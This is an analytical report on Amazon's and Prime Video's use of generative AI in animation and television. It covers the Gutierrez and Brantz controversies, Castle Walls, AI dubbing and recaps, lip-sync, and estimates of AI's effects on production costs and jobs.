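In its first report on the Wednesday announcement, *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*, Cartoon Brew was not surprised that content farms and former studio executives would use generative AI, but it had not expected Gutierrez to. Artists knew him for a handmade style and for speaking up on their behalf. He had criticised generative AI in posts in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*. Somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout".

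Gutierrez answered that his goal was "artists driving tech, and not the other way around". In a statement to the Los Angeles Times, he called the series an experiment that might fail and promised to be as cautious and ethical as possible, C21Media reported in *Cuppy creator slams BuzzFeed Studios over Amazon AI animation based on character*.

His argument assumes that studios will adopt these tools whatever artists do. That was reasonable, since Netflix had recently launched an animation studio built around generative AI and was hiring staff for it. If the assumption is right, an artist who takes part while engineers are still designing the software can press for features that animators need, such as exact control over a pose, instead of leaving those choices to the engineers.

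Gutierrez's critics thought he would mainly make the technology respectable. Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans* describes a debate over whether established creators who join such projects speed up AI adoption across the industry. Both sides could be right, since the same person can improve a tool and help to sell it. They differ over how much influence a creator really has. Amazon had asked for feedback but was free to ignore it, while it could use his name in its publicity from the first day.

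On Thursday 28 May, Gutierrez wrote that many people were happy for him and many were very angry. He left the comments open so people could "get it all out", but said he would report death threats and any threats to his family, according to Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*.

That day the director Guillermo del Toro, who had produced *The Book of Life*, posted in support of *I Am Frankelda*, the first feature-length Mexican stop-motion film. He repeatedly praised it and other animated films as "made by humans for humans". Kotaku (2026) treated the posts as part of the reaction among Gutierrez's peers, though del Toro didn't name him. The timing and the choice of film make that reading plausible, since *Punky Duck* was going to use AI to imitate stop motion.

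On Friday 29 May Gutierrez announced that he was leaving the programme and would not make the series. He said he had meant to showcase new and experienced artists directing the technology, apologised to those he had upset and promised to "do better moving forward".

He did not say exactly what had changed his mind, as Jamie Lang, the publisher of Cartoon Brew, pointed out. The apology suggests that the disapproval of other artists mattered most, though the threats may have contributed. He also had professional reasons to care what other artists thought, since he was developing a Speedy Gonzales film with Warner Bros. and an animation director needs artists who want to work with him. Nothing in his statement suggests that Nara had worked poorly or that Amazon had treated him badly, so his withdrawal is poor evidence about the quality of the software. It does show that Amazon may have trouble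 recruiting well-known animators, even when it offers money and quick approval.

In Masunaga's newsletter the following week, an Amazon spokesperson said the company respected the creator's decision to withdraw and remained excited about the fund. The spokesperson also praised his talent and the world he had created. It is unclear who owns the pilot or whether the public will ever see it.

### Who controls the cupcake?

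Loryn Brantz joined BuzzFeed in 2014 and worked there as an illustrator and creative director. The cupcake, known as Cuppy, grew out of a rejected idea for a children's book, according to IBTimes UK's *'An Assault on Artists'*. Cuppy gave blunt life advice in a sweet, pastel-coloured comic and went viral in 2017. Ferguson's *Meet the Three SVA Alumni Behind BuzzFeed’s ‘Good Advice Cupcake’* (2019) recounts that Zee Myers, who ran BuzzFeed's Media Labs division, saw that the character could work in animation. An eight-episode web series followed in 2019. Brantz left the company in 2023, and BuzzFeed kept the rights.

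Brantz learned from a leak that BuzzFeed was discussing an AI series. She says she pleaded with Jonah Peretti, the former chief executive who now runs BuzzFeed's AI business, and refused when he tried to persuade her to sign a non-disclosure agreement. After the announcement, she wrote on Instagram that BuzzFeed had turned a character based on her personality into a "soulless AI puppet". She urged people to boycott the company and all animation made with AI.

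BuzzFeed replied that it would have loved to involve her, but that she opposed AI in all its forms. The company said her opposition could not determine what it did with a character it owned or stop other people from working on the series. It told Wired that it was pleased to revive a "dormant library series".

The two accounts are compatible on the main points. BuzzFeed wanted Brantz to take part in an AI production, and she did not want it made at all. The accounts do not make clear what BuzzFeed had promised her earlier. Brantz says the company repeatedly assured her that it would never use Cuppy without her input and told her that she would never need legal protection. BuzzFeed's published reply does not mention such assurances, and IBTimes UK reports that the company has not directly answered her claim that she could learn more only if she accepted strict conditions.

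BuzzFeed seems to have the stronger legal position. Under American copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees create as part of their jobs. Ferguson's article, written long before the dispute, describes Brantz as an employee who had drawn the cupcake for another BuzzFeed project. The rejected children's book could complicate matters if she had drawn the character before she was hired or outside her work. An informal promise can be hard to prove and harder to enforce. Brantz has said she is considering legal action but is not very optimistic.

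The case also shows a limit of Amazon's February promise to protect intellectual property. The promise protects whoever brings material to the platform, in this case BuzzFeed. Nara's provenance record could credit Cuppy's design to Brantz, but it would not give her a say in how anyone used the design.

### The wider objections

Much of the criticism was about generative AI in general. Many artists object that AI models learned from copyrighted pictures without permission from the people who made them. Amazon responds that it trained its own models on films and series it already owns, and that Nara tracks where material comes from. This addresses only part of the objection, because Nara also uses outside models, and Amazon's own models were probably trained on other footage first.

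A company can also own a series without having its artists' consent to train AI on it. Kyra Kupetsky, the animator and voice actor who adapted *The Good Advice Cupcake* for the web, briefly quit her own series, *Chikn Nuggit*, a couple of months before the Amazon announcement. Creative Bloq reports that she disagreed with BuzzFeed over its plan to use the show to train AI.

Other artists worry about jobs, especially the junior ones where people learn the trade. BuzzFeed had compared its use of AI to Disney's adoption of Xerox machines, which it said made "inbetweening" easier. Inbetweening means drawing the frames between an animator's main poses, often a beginner's job. Brantz called the comparison misleading because the machines only copied finished lines so that nobody had to redraw them, and human artists still drew the frames in between. She is right about what the machines did, but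 they also replaced much of the hand inking at Disney, so the history is not especially reassuring about jobs.

Brantz added that production assistants often learn enough from the work to become storytellers or producers. Cheng replies to such worries that smaller crews will make more programmes and the total number of jobs will grow. He also told Masunaga that experienced people become "even more valuable" with the tools. That may well be true, but it leaves open where the next experienced people will come from, since a larger total could still include fewer jobs for beginners.

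Cartoon Brew described unions as wary of the training data and job losses. Its first report did not quote a statement on Amazon's programme from the Animation Guild, which represents Hollywood animation workers.

People also complained about the low quality of the images, including those Amazon had chosen for its own publicity, according to Cartoon Brew. Fans of *KPop Demon Hunters*, Netflix's Oscar-winning animated film, thought *Love, Diana Music Hunters* was a poor copy, and one called it a "whitewashed bootleg". Creative Bloq suspected that Amazon saw the series mainly as a demonstration of Nara.

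The complaint about copying is about the choice of story. People imitated successful films long before generative AI, although faster production could make it easier to release an imitation while the original is still popular. A few stills can't show whether the characters move well or stay the same from shot to shot, so the quality of the pictures has to be judged from finished episodes. Cheng responds to concerns about quality by saying that AI can't make anything good without a person behind it. Many of his critics would agree, but they doubt that a company trying to cut costs will pay for enough people.

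Consent was the central issue in Brantz's case, and The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* used it to attack Cheng's claim that the programme was "human-centric". Cheng meant that the tools would strengthen human creativity and allow people to make some shows that would otherwise be impossible. Amazon could meet that standard by employing a room full of writers and animators on *Cupcake & Friends*, but this would not satisfy Brantz, who invented the character and had refused her consent.

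Artists also raised the environmental cost of generative AI, which Amazon did not address in its announcement.

The anger online is an unreliable measure of opinion. Cartoon Brew found the reaction on social media overwhelmingly negative, while IBTimes UK described the public as split over the cupcake, with some arguing that a company may reuse a character it owns. Angry people are more likely to post, and many of those who did were artists or animation fans. The online reaction also excludes three- and four-year-olds, who may be a large part of the audience for a talking cupcake.

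### The remaining series

After Gutierrez withdrew, two of the three series remained, *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*. The Decoder had described all three as already in production in May, but Amazon had set no release date. As of early December 2026, neither remaining series has a publicly known release date, and no second group of series from the fund is known. Six months is a short time to make an animated series conventionally, so the wait alone does not indicate trouble, though Amazon had presented speed as one of Nara's main advantages.

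Other AI-made programmes reached Prime Video first. Barmack reported that by late October the service was streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-episode drama from the Turkish company Ay Yapım that used AI for much of its visual work.

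## What other AI-made material has Prime Video shown, and how did viewers respond?

*Castle Walls* came from outside Amazon, and so did *Çukur: Vartolu*, an AI-made film that Prime Video bought in October 2026. Prime Video has also used AI to dub foreign programmes, recap old seasons and alter actors' lip movements. Viewers reacted most clearly to the dubs and recaps. In December 2025 Amazon withdrew its English AI dubs of several anime titles after complaints. It also withdrew its video recaps that month after one got the plot of *Fallout* wrong.

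Press reports often treat all of this as one Amazon project. The headline of GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore* calls *Castle Walls* Amazon's "first fully AI-generated television series". A Russian radio report, Говорит Москва's *Первый созданный искусственным интеллектом сериал вышел на Amazon*, covered the release and said Amazon planned three more animated projects, apparently those from the GenAI Creators' Fund. Gutierrez had withdrawn by then, leaving only two. AppleMagazine called the fund's series "Prime Video AI shows" but linked them to Project Nara, which sets them apart from everything else in the table.

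| Material | Who made it | Amazon's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cupcake & Friends*, *Love, Diana Music Hunters* | BuzzFeed Studios; Albie Hecht and pocket.watch | AI Studio ordered them and supplied Nara | Announced May 2026 |
| *Castle Walls* | AI Yapım, a subsidiary of Ay Yapım | Prime Video streams it | Released 12 August 2026 |
| *Çukur: Vartolu* | Ay Yapım | Prime Video bought the worldwide rights | Sale reported October 2026 |
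| AI dubs | Prime Video | Added them to programmes licensed from other companies | Began March 2025; English anime dubs withdrawn December 2025 |
| Video recaps | Prime Video | Made them for its own series | Began November 2025; withdrawn December 2025 |
| Lip synchronisation | Prime Video | Added it to its German series *Maxton Hall* | Began September 2026 |

### How people and software made Castle Walls

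*Castle Walls*, or *Surlar* in Turkish, is a historical drama in two 15-minute episodes. It draws on the legend of Alamut, a mountain fortress. Most public information about the production comes from the company's launch text, which TodoTV News (2026) published.

Two experienced television writers, Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim, wrote the script. Artists drew the characters and locations by hand before any AI processing began, and the company put some of the sketches in its press kit. An in-house AI system then produced storyboards, and the company's video model, AYDNA, generated the footage. Human voice artists recorded the dialogue in every language.

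The team built the first episode shot by shot with inpainting, in which software fills in a chosen part of a picture to match the rest. This is laborious because someone has to choose the area and check the result each time. For the second episode, the team added newer generative tools. According to GamesBeat, roughly two years of AI development separate the episodes.

Ay Yapım had announced the series in 2025, and nothing in the launch material suggests that AI Studio or Project Nara was involved. Amazon seems only to have distributed it. The series shows that Prime Video is willing to stream AI-generated drama, but it provides no evidence about the quality of Amazon's tools.

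### Was it "fully AI-generated"?

The launch text uses this phrase and also says people made all the creative decisions. Both statements can be true if "AI-generated" refers only to the pictures. The headline of Barmack's article says "fully AI-made", but the body says AI did "much of the visual work", which fits the known facts better.

The acting is harder to classify. The company says the performances are not AI-generated. That is clearly true of the voices, but it is unclear how the team produced the characters' facial and body movements. AI supplied a large part of the performance if AYDNA generated those movements, but much less if the team filmed actors and used their movements as a guide.

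Accounts from before the release describe a much more automated production. aivancity, a French school that teaches AI, reported that a language model had written the script and that the voices were cloned. *The New Threshold of Creative Labor* (Sönmez and Gülay, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the production used ChatGPT, Midjourney, Runway and the voice generator ElevenLabs, along with the in-house model. Some of these reports may have been wrong, or the company may have changed its plans or used synthetic voices as placeholders until the actors recorded their lines.

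AI Yapım says it trained AYDNA only on programmes from Ay Yapım's own licensed catalogue, and GamesBeat presents this as a way to avoid the disputes over data that other companies collected without permission. But the claim covers only AYDNA, and Говорит Москва still listed ChatGPT, Midjourney and Runway as sources of the visuals after the release. The launch text doesn't name the newer tools used in the second episode. If a still from Midjourney guided a shot, that shot also depends on Midjourney's training data.

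The catalogue, like Amazon's film library, is probably too small to train a general video model from scratch. A narrower model that only fills in parts of existing pictures could be trained on less material, which may be why the first episode relied on inpainting.

### Was it the first?

The company's claim covers only long-form series made entirely with AI that premiered on a major international streaming service and were released worldwide, including in the United States. GamesBeat shortened this to "the world's first entirely AI-created television show". Variety's *AI-Generated Turkish Series ‘Castle Walls’ Launches on Prime Video* (2026) reported only that the series was "being touted as" a first.

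The short version of the claim is wrong even within Turkey. PR Newswire's *Türkiye’s First Fully AI-Animated Series “Oyun Avcıları” Premieres on TRT Avaz* (2025) announced an AI-made animated series almost eight months earlier, on 23 December 2025. TRT Avaz is a channel of the Turkish state broadcaster, so *Oyun Avcıları* ("Game Hunters") doesn't disprove the narrower claim about global streaming. It runs for 65 minutes over 13 episodes, compared with 30 minutes for *Castle Walls*, though neither is long enough to fit the term "long-form" well.

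The makers of *Oyun Avcıları* also published production figures, which most AI productions don't release. According to AI Spectrum India, the team generated 60,000 seconds of video for the 3,900 seconds on screen, so it used about one second in 15. It also made about 18,000 pictures for 2,400 final compositions and combined more than ten AI systems. The totals include early experiments, so they overstate the waste on an ordinary shot, but people still had to look through nearly 17 hours of video to choose about one hour.

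It is unclear how many people watched *Castle Walls* or what they thought of it. Variety and GamesBeat published their articles on the day of the release, too early to report a reaction. Barmack, writing in late October, wrote mainly about what it meant for the business. He recalled that Hollywood had accepted AI for backgrounds and repairs but had considered it "radioactive" for a studio to put its name on AI-generated entertainment.

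### Çukur: Vartolu

Prime Video's next purchase from Ay Yapım was an AI-made film about the childhood of Vartolu Sadettin, one of the best-known characters in the hit Turkish crime series *Çukur* ("The Pit"). Maslak (2026), in *Çukur dizisi hayranlarına müjde! Vartolu Sadettin geri dönüyor!*, reported on 10 October that Prime Video had bought the global rights. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ ile yapılan Çukur* also reported the sale. As with *Castle Walls*, Ay Yapım made the film and Amazon acquired it.

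A story about Vartolu's childhood suits the technology because the boy can have a new face. A film about the adult Vartolu would invite comparison with the actor viewers remember, and a generated copy of that actor's face would raise questions of consent. It is also unclear whether the team used AYDNA. If it did, the old episodes could have supplied many pictures of the neighbourhood, but few of Vartolu as a child.

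The film should be a more demanding test than *Castle Walls* because fans know how the series looked and how its characters talked, while few viewers have a fixed idea of medieval Alamut. Fans may also be more willing to try an AI-made film because they already care about the character, so a large audience would not necessarily mean that viewers liked the images.

### AI dubbing

Prime Video began testing AI-aided dubbing in March 2025 on 12 licensed films and series, in English and Latin American Spanish. It chose titles that had no dub, and language professionals checked the results. Without AI, an obscure film may not get even a mediocre dub.

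That argument was weaker for the anime dubs that viewers noticed around the end of November 2025. Prime Video had added English tracks labelled "AI beta" to titles including *Banana Fish*, *Vinland Saga* and *No Game No Life: Zero*. Human casts had already dubbed the last two. Viewers shared clips in which the voices stayed flat through emotional scenes, and voice actors objected to AI replacing their work. Amazon removed the English AI tracks within days.

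Anime fans were a difficult audience for such a test because many of them know the voice actors by name and compare different dubs of the same scene. Viewers of a little-known drama might have complained less, but the clips had a fault that anyone could hear.

### The Fallout recap

Prime Video had offered short written summaries of episodes and seasons since November 2024. A year later it began testing video recaps in the United States for a few of its own series, including *Fallout*. Software picked out the important events, chose clips and added music and a synthetic narrator.

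The *Fallout* recap placed a flashback in the 1950s. The scene is set in 2077, in a world that kept the clothes, cars and advertisements of the 1950s, and the software probably based the date on how the scene looked. The recap also misrepresented the choice that one of the main characters faces at the end of the season. After viewers pointed out the errors, Amazon took down the video recaps in December 2025, days before the second season began.

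A person who had watched the season could have caught both mistakes in a few minutes, so the incident is a warning about poor checking as much as about AI. Checking will also matter for Nara, where artists will have to find errors in far more footage.

### Changing actors' lips

In September 2026 Prime Video introduced AI lip synchronisation on the English dub of *Maxton Hall*, a German series. TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026) reported that the feature was available worldwide for the first two seasons and would be included with the third and last, due in early December. Il Post's *Amazon ha introdotto la sincronizzazione labiale del doppiaggio tramite l'AI* (2026) noted that Amazon was using it only for this English dub.

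Prime Video's dubbing system changes actors' lip movements to match the translated dialogue. According to gen-ai.news' *Amazon Prime Video’s new AI tech matches lips to dubbed audio* (2026), it combines AI with visual effects techniques to reshape or retime the lip movements, which helps most in close-ups. In ordinary dubbing, a translator looks for an English line of about the right length, preferably with a "b", "m" or "p" where the German actor's lips close, and the voice actor times the delivery to match. With Prime Video's system, a translator could choose the best line even if it doesn't fit the original lip movements.

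The drawback is that the recorded performance changes. The mouth carries much of an actor's expression, and Jon Erwin considered faces too intricate to generate when he made *Moses*. PC Format's *Amazon sztukę aktorską ma głęboko gdzieś* (2026) accuses Amazon in its headline of caring nothing for the art of acting, and mocks people who switch off a series because they hear a foreign language. This is one Polish journalist's opinion, and viewers who dislike subtitles may well disagree. Viewers who prefer the original can still watch it in German.

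Prime Video plans to extend the system to more titles. Kelly Day, Prime Video's head of international, told a television convention in London that AI was the industry's next shift and "the biggest yet" (Priestley, 2026, *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries*).

### Does it matter what viewers are told?

Viewers could tell from the "AI beta" tag on the anime dubs that they were AI-made before pressing play. Labeling is simple when a soundtrack is entirely synthetic. Labeling a drama is harder, because "made with AI" would apply equally to *Castle Walls* and to a series with one AI-generated crowd. A more useful label would name what AI made, such as the voices, backgrounds or characters.

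Ay Yapım made AI the main selling point of *Castle Walls*, while Albert Cheng has said he doesn't want audiences to notice a difference. In experiments with pictures and short texts, people often rate the same work lower when told that AI made it. A television series' story and familiar characters could make the label matter less once people are watching, but the label might still stop them from starting.

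The complaints about Prime Video's AI features are therefore uneven as evidence. Some people would have objected to the anime dubs however good they were, but the wrong date in the *Fallout* recap was an error regardless of whether AI or a person wrote it.

Both episodes of *Castle Walls* have the same label and writers, but the second used newer tools. The show is therefore unusually useful for separating viewers' reactions to the label from their reactions to the quality. If viewers who watched both rated the second much higher, better images would be a likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because the second episode tells a different part of the story and people who hated the first probably would not have watched it.

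## How much cheaper does AI make a film or series?

Albert Cheng says AI can halve the cost of a show or even cut it to almost a fifth. AI seems to make some shots much cheaper, but that doesn't mean it can do the same for a whole live-action series, because most of the budget pays for people, sets and filming. Neither Amazon nor its partners have published a budget that could be used to check Cheng's claim.

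### What Amazon and its partners claim

In June 2026, Cheng estimated to Masunaga that an episode that used to cost $10 million would cost between about $2 million and $5 million. He had made a bolder claim in March, telling Axios that "we can actually fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one". He did not name a production that had achieved such savings in either interview.

Jon Erwin said that "those things" could be done three to five times faster and at less than 30% of the cost, according to the Miami Herald. It is unclear whether he meant entire productions or only the parts that AI generates. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of *House of David*, said that each cost less than $5 million, although studios had generally thought the show needed $12 to $15 million an episode. By those figures, his episodes cost at most 33% to 42% of the expected amount. Erwin would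 not disclose the budgets of *House of David* or *Moses*.

Two other claims cover only the AI images. Erwin put the Goliath sequence at a couple of weeks of work instead of four or five months, which is roughly ten times faster, but Runway's page gives no costs. According to TheWrap, he also called the cost of the AI shots in season 2 "minuscule" compared with that of traditional effects.

### Where the money goes

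Producers separate "above-the-line" costs, for the writers, producers, director and leading actors, from "below-the-line" costs, for crew, equipment, sets and travel. *AI Use Cases in Hollywood*, by the media analyst Doug Shapiro, breaks down the budgets of big films and the most expensive television. Above-the-line costs make up 15–20% of the total, the crew and the shoot 50%, and post-production, mostly visual effects, another 25–30%. Other costs make up the small remainder. About two-thirds of the total pays for labour.

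A Macmillan textbook divides the budget of a new television programme very differently, with about 60% above the line and 40% below it. It counts editors as above the line, and ordinary television has far fewer effects than the productions Shapiro describes. In long-running hits such as *Friends*, the actors' pay can raise the above-the-line share further.

To find the new cost of a production as a share of the old one, multiply each item's share of the old budget, s, by the fraction of its cost that remains, r, and add up the results:

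new cost / old cost = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

The table applies this to a budget based on Shapiro's figures. The split of post-production into 20% for effects and 7% for editing, sound and music is an assumption. All numbers are percentages of the old budget.

| Item | Old budget | Only effects get cheaper | The shoot shrinks too | A fall to one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, producers, director, cast | 18 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
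| Crew, sets, travel, filming | 50 | 50 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Visual effects | 20 | 6 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Editing, sound, music | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Overheads and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **86** | **61** | **20** |

If effects make up 20% of a production's budget, cutting their cost by 70%, as Erwin's figure would suggest, lowers the total by 14%, assuming nothing else changes. Eliminating the cost of effects entirely would save 20%.

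The total falls to 61% if the cost of the shoot also halves. A production could halve that cost by replacing foreign locations with a soundstage, building fewer sets and filming for fewer days. But AI has so far changed this part of the budget least. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 media leaders, found that studios use AI less during the shoot than before or after it.

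Cutting the cost to one fifth is much harder. In the last column, the people above the line receive half as much as before, and everything else costs about 13% of what it did. If those people keep their old pay, they use up 18 of the available 20 points, and the rest of the production has to cost about a fortieth of what it did. Cheng has promised to keep using human writers, actors, directors and heads of department, so he can't save much by doing without them. Cutting the cost to half is more realistic. With above-the-line pay unchanged, the rest of the budget would have to shrink to 39% of its old size. But in the textbook's figures, above-the-line pay makes up 60% of the budget, so even halving the cost is impossible without reducing that pay.

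Animation is a better candidate, since it has no locations or film crew. To bring a budget down to a fifth, the items that AI makes cheaper must account for more than 80% of it. If making the pictures takes 90% of an animated series' budget, and the writing, voices and music cost as much as before, the cost of the pictures would have to fall to about 11% of its old level. The pilots from the closed beta can't show whether Nara achieves this, because Amazon has published only how long they took to make.

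### Do the claims fit together?

Erwin's and Thomas's figures are roughly compatible, since 30 per cent of $12 to $15 million is $3.6 to $4.5 million, which is "less than $5 million". But the two men worked on the same show, so their figures are not independent.

It is harder to see how AI could account for the whole difference. Thomas's figures imply a saving of at least $7 to $10 million an episode. Season 2 had at most 400 AI shots, or 50 per episode if it had eight episodes like season 1, so AI would have had to save an average of $140,000 to $200,000 per shot. Avoiding a real battle with thousands of extras might save that much, but few television effects shots cost nearly that much. If Thomas's figure also covers season 1, the explanation is even less plausible. That season had 73 AI shots among 850 effects shots, according to the Allard School of Law page, and each would have had to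 save an average of $770,000 or more.

Much of the difference must therefore have other causes, such as a little-known lead actor, or the estimate of $12 to $15 million was too high. A drama can also cost under $5 million an episode for reasons unrelated to AI, as *The Pitt* does with its single hospital set.

Erwin's figures for time and cost also match closely. Work that goes three to five times faster takes 20% to 33% of the old time, and he put the cost at under 30%. Time and cost would fall together like this if nearly all the money paid for hours of labour, which is largely true of effects work. A star's fee and the rent of a stage booked for the season don't depend on the hours worked, so his estimate is more believable for the effects than for a whole series.

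Time saved on separate tasks doesn't add up the way saved money does, because departments work in parallel. The Goliath sequence may have been finished months early, but season 1 had 777 other effects shots and couldn't come out until the slowest of them was ready. *Moses* benefited more because AI shortened preparation, which everybody was waiting for. The Miami Herald reports that a project like this would previously have taken six months to prepare. Erwin told an industry conference that his team had needed three weeks.

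### Comparisons with shows nobody made

The figure of $12 to $15 million an episode for *House of David* is a guess about the cost of a hypothetical production, and it depends on how lavish that production is assumed to be. Erwin wanted armies of 100,000 on each side. Without AI, he would hardly have paid traditional artists to create them all. He would have written a smaller battle or filmed it from closer up, so the fair comparison is with the cost of that version.

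Erwin more or less accepts this. When the Los Angeles Times asked about the extras that AI had displaced, he said that the cost of *Moses* shouldn't be compared with what it would have cost otherwise, because it "would have never been made otherwise". If so, AI did not save Amazon any money on *Moses*, but led it to pay for an additional series. That may still have been an excellent purchase.

Because the budgets are secret, outsiders also can't tell whether two totals include the same things and can therefore be compared. One may be before tax rebates and the other after. A software company may charge very little to win a famous customer, and a production backed by a cloud company may pay less than the market price for computing. Another studio using the same method would have to pay full price for both.

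*Tech in Content Production*, a brief the consultancy Bain wrote during the 2023 strikes, describes a science-fiction script that a major studio sold because it did not expect to make its money back. The buyer replanned the film around virtual production and cut the budget by more than 40%. This comparison is more convincing than Thomas's because somebody seriously proposed to spend the original budget, and both budgets were for the same script. But Bain does not name the film, and the buyer may also have simplified scenes or hired cheaper actors.

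Bain estimated that using LED walls on a $200 million science-fiction sequel would save $30 to $40 million in total. It expected the walls to halve the weeks of shooting and cut the cost of the production days by as much as two-thirds. A two-thirds cut would save about $67 million if the shoot took half the budget. The total saving is smaller partly because the studio has to spend heavily on digital sets and characters before filming starts. Generative AI could reduce that expense if Erwin's team really can make settings in days instead of weeks.

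### The costs that are easy to leave out

A price per finished shot can leave out the failed attempts. Erwin's team tried 18 versions of the Red Sea and discarded those that didn't work, and the makers of the Turkish series *Oyun Avcıları* generated about 15 seconds of video for every second they used. The computing may still be cheap. At an assumed price of 50 cents a second, the 60,000 seconds generated for the Turkish series would have cost $30,000, which is small compared with the budget of an expensive drama. It costs more to pay skilled people to write the requests, watch all the results and decide what to keep.

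People also have to repair the clips they choose. In *To what extent is AI being used in movies and TV today?*, Follows (2026) looked for named productions in which AI had done some of the work, and found that the successful uses were "mostly the boring kind". On *Dune: Part Two*, the effects team had to turn characters' eyes blue in about a thousand shots, so it trained a small neural network on a few example frames. Foundry, which makes the software, reported that 40% of the shots needed no manual touch-up, which leaves about 600 that did. If each of those had taken half as long as painting the eyes by hand, the job would still have needed 30% of the labour of painting every shot by hand. This was also a narrow task and everyone knew what the right result looked like, whereas a generated crowd can go wrong in many more ways.

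AI also creates new work for lawyers and producers. Lori McCreary, a producer whom McKinsey interviewed, now has to ask whether a writer used AI on a script and document where people contributed, so that the company can show that it can copyright the material. This could take up a noticeable part of a cheap production's budget, since making the images for less money doesn't reduce the paperwork.

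The tools also cost money to buy or build. Netflix reportedly paid up to $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). If Netflix used InterPositive's software on 300 titles a year for five years, that would come to up to $400,000 a title. An expensive series could easily absorb this, but it might cancel the saving on a modest documentary. Amazon has to pay the engineers and scientists who build Nara, whether or not it charges any of their salaries to the shows that use the platform.

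### What other studios report

The most specific recent figure comes from Netflix, which said on its July earnings call that *The American Experiment*, a documentary series about American history, contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, made twice as fast and at half the cost "of previous options" (Netflix, 2026). This is better evidence than most of the claims about *House of David*, because it concerns finished work of a stated length and a public company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors. But Netflix did not give a dollar amount or explain what the previous options were. They could have been traditional effects or filming actors in costume on location.

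The 17 minutes are also a small part of a five-episode series. If the episodes average 50 minutes, the AI footage fills about 7% of the running time. Historical scenes cost more than interviews, so suppose these minutes would have taken 20% of the budget. Halving their cost would then save 10% of the total. Netflix claimed to have halved the cost of some footage, not of the whole series.

Netflix's earlier example was *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series from 2025, in which AI helped create a collapsing building in Buenos Aires. According to IBC, Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said this took a tenth of the time it would have taken with traditional tools. He gave no cost figure, saying only that the usual method would not have been feasible on the show's budget, which Film Stories gives as $15 million. So without AI, the series would probably have had a less ambitious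 collapse or none at all.

Netflix says the same is true of other productions. By July it had used generative AI on about 300 titles in 2026, mainly in post-production, and it told shareholders in a letter that the results were better, faster and cheaper than those of traditional methods, according to TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year*. Sarandos added on the call that many of these productions would otherwise have left out important shots for lack of money or time. In such cases AI makes the show better but slightly more expensive, because leaving the shots out would have cost nothing.

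George Strompolos, who runs the AI studio Promise, expects films that combine real actors with AI to cost 20% to 50% less than conventional ones, according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* (2026). An executive at Obsidian, the AI studio of Ron Howard and Brian Grazer's company Imagine Entertainment, puts the saving at 30% to 40%. Both men have a business to promote, but their estimates for whole films are still close to the 39% in the table for the case where effects and the shoot both become much cheaper, and far below four-fifths.

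McKinsey's figures are lower. The media leaders it interviewed saw potential productivity gains of 5% to 10% in particular uses, mostly in planning before the shoot. A 10% gain on a task that takes a tenth of the budget saves about 1% of the total. McKinsey estimates that in 2030 AI could affect about $10 billion, or roughly 20%, of American spending on original programmes. Even if AI made all of that work free, the average budget would fall by only a fifth. Some studios could do much better than the average, and Jamie Vickers, a partner at McKinsey, expects the successful ones to make equivalent programmes with around 30% less effort. Video models are improving quickly, so these forecasts may be too low.

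The outside evidence makes a saving of half or more believable for suitable effects shots. For a whole effects-heavy live-action production, a reasonable guess is 10% to 40%, but only productions that also move most of the shoot onto a stage could reach the upper end. A drama that is mostly dialogue would save less.

These savings may never reduce a studio's total spending. Netflix expects to spend up to $20 billion on programmes in 2026, compared with $17.1 billion in 2025, and Sarandos said it would probably put any savings into making more programmes. Cheng has said the same about Amazon. Filmmakers can also spend the savings on making the same film more spectacular, as they did with computer-generated effects. McKinsey's Alec Wrubel points out that the first *Star Wars* film cost about $60 million in today's money, while *The Rise of Skywalker*, made in 2019 with far better tools, cost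 around $600 million.

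## Would cheaper production create or destroy jobs?

Cheaper production creates more paid work only if studios make enough extra shows to offset the smaller crews and shorter schedules. Albert Cheng expects Amazon to make more shows with the same money, but if spending stays the same, total pay can rise only if a larger share goes to people. American film and television production has lost about 100,000 jobs since 2022, though most of them disappeared before studios were using AI video much.

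### Amazon's case for more jobs

Cheng accepts that crews will shrink. He told Masunaga that Amazon will make more productions and finish each one sooner, so people will move on to the next job faster and "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". He also expects new kinds of jobs.

Jon Erwin told the Miami Herald that the greater threat to jobs is how expensive productions have become and how long they take. He argues that a show employing 100 people is better than a rejected show, which pays nobody, and that studios will "employ more people in aggregate" if they approve more shows. His example is *Moses*, which he says would not exist without AI.

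The two arguments don't fit together well. Cheng wants to make more shows with the money Amazon already spends. If that budget is fixed, the alternative to *Moses* was a different show, perhaps with a larger crew. Erwin's comparison with no show at all works only if cheap productions lead a studio to spend more in total. Cheng doesn't describe such an increase, though it can happen, and Netflix is raising its programme budget while it adopts AI.

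### Hires and paid weeks

People who work on films usually have a contract for one production at a time, so the number of hires is a poor measure of how much work there is. A better one is

paid weeks = productions × crew × weeks per production

If the crew shrinks to a fraction c of its old size and the schedule to a fraction w of its old length, the studio has to make 1/(c × w) times as many productions to provide the same number of paid weeks. Suppose a conventional series employs 200 people for 20 weeks, or 4,000 paid weeks in total. If AI halves both the crew and the schedule, each series provides only 1,000 paid weeks, so the studio has to make four series to provide as much work as one did before.

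| Productions | Hires | Paid weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conventional series | 200 | 4,000 |
| 2 series with AI | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 series with AI | 300 | 3,000 |
| 4 series with AI | 400 | 4,000 |
| 5 series with AI | 500 | 5,000 |

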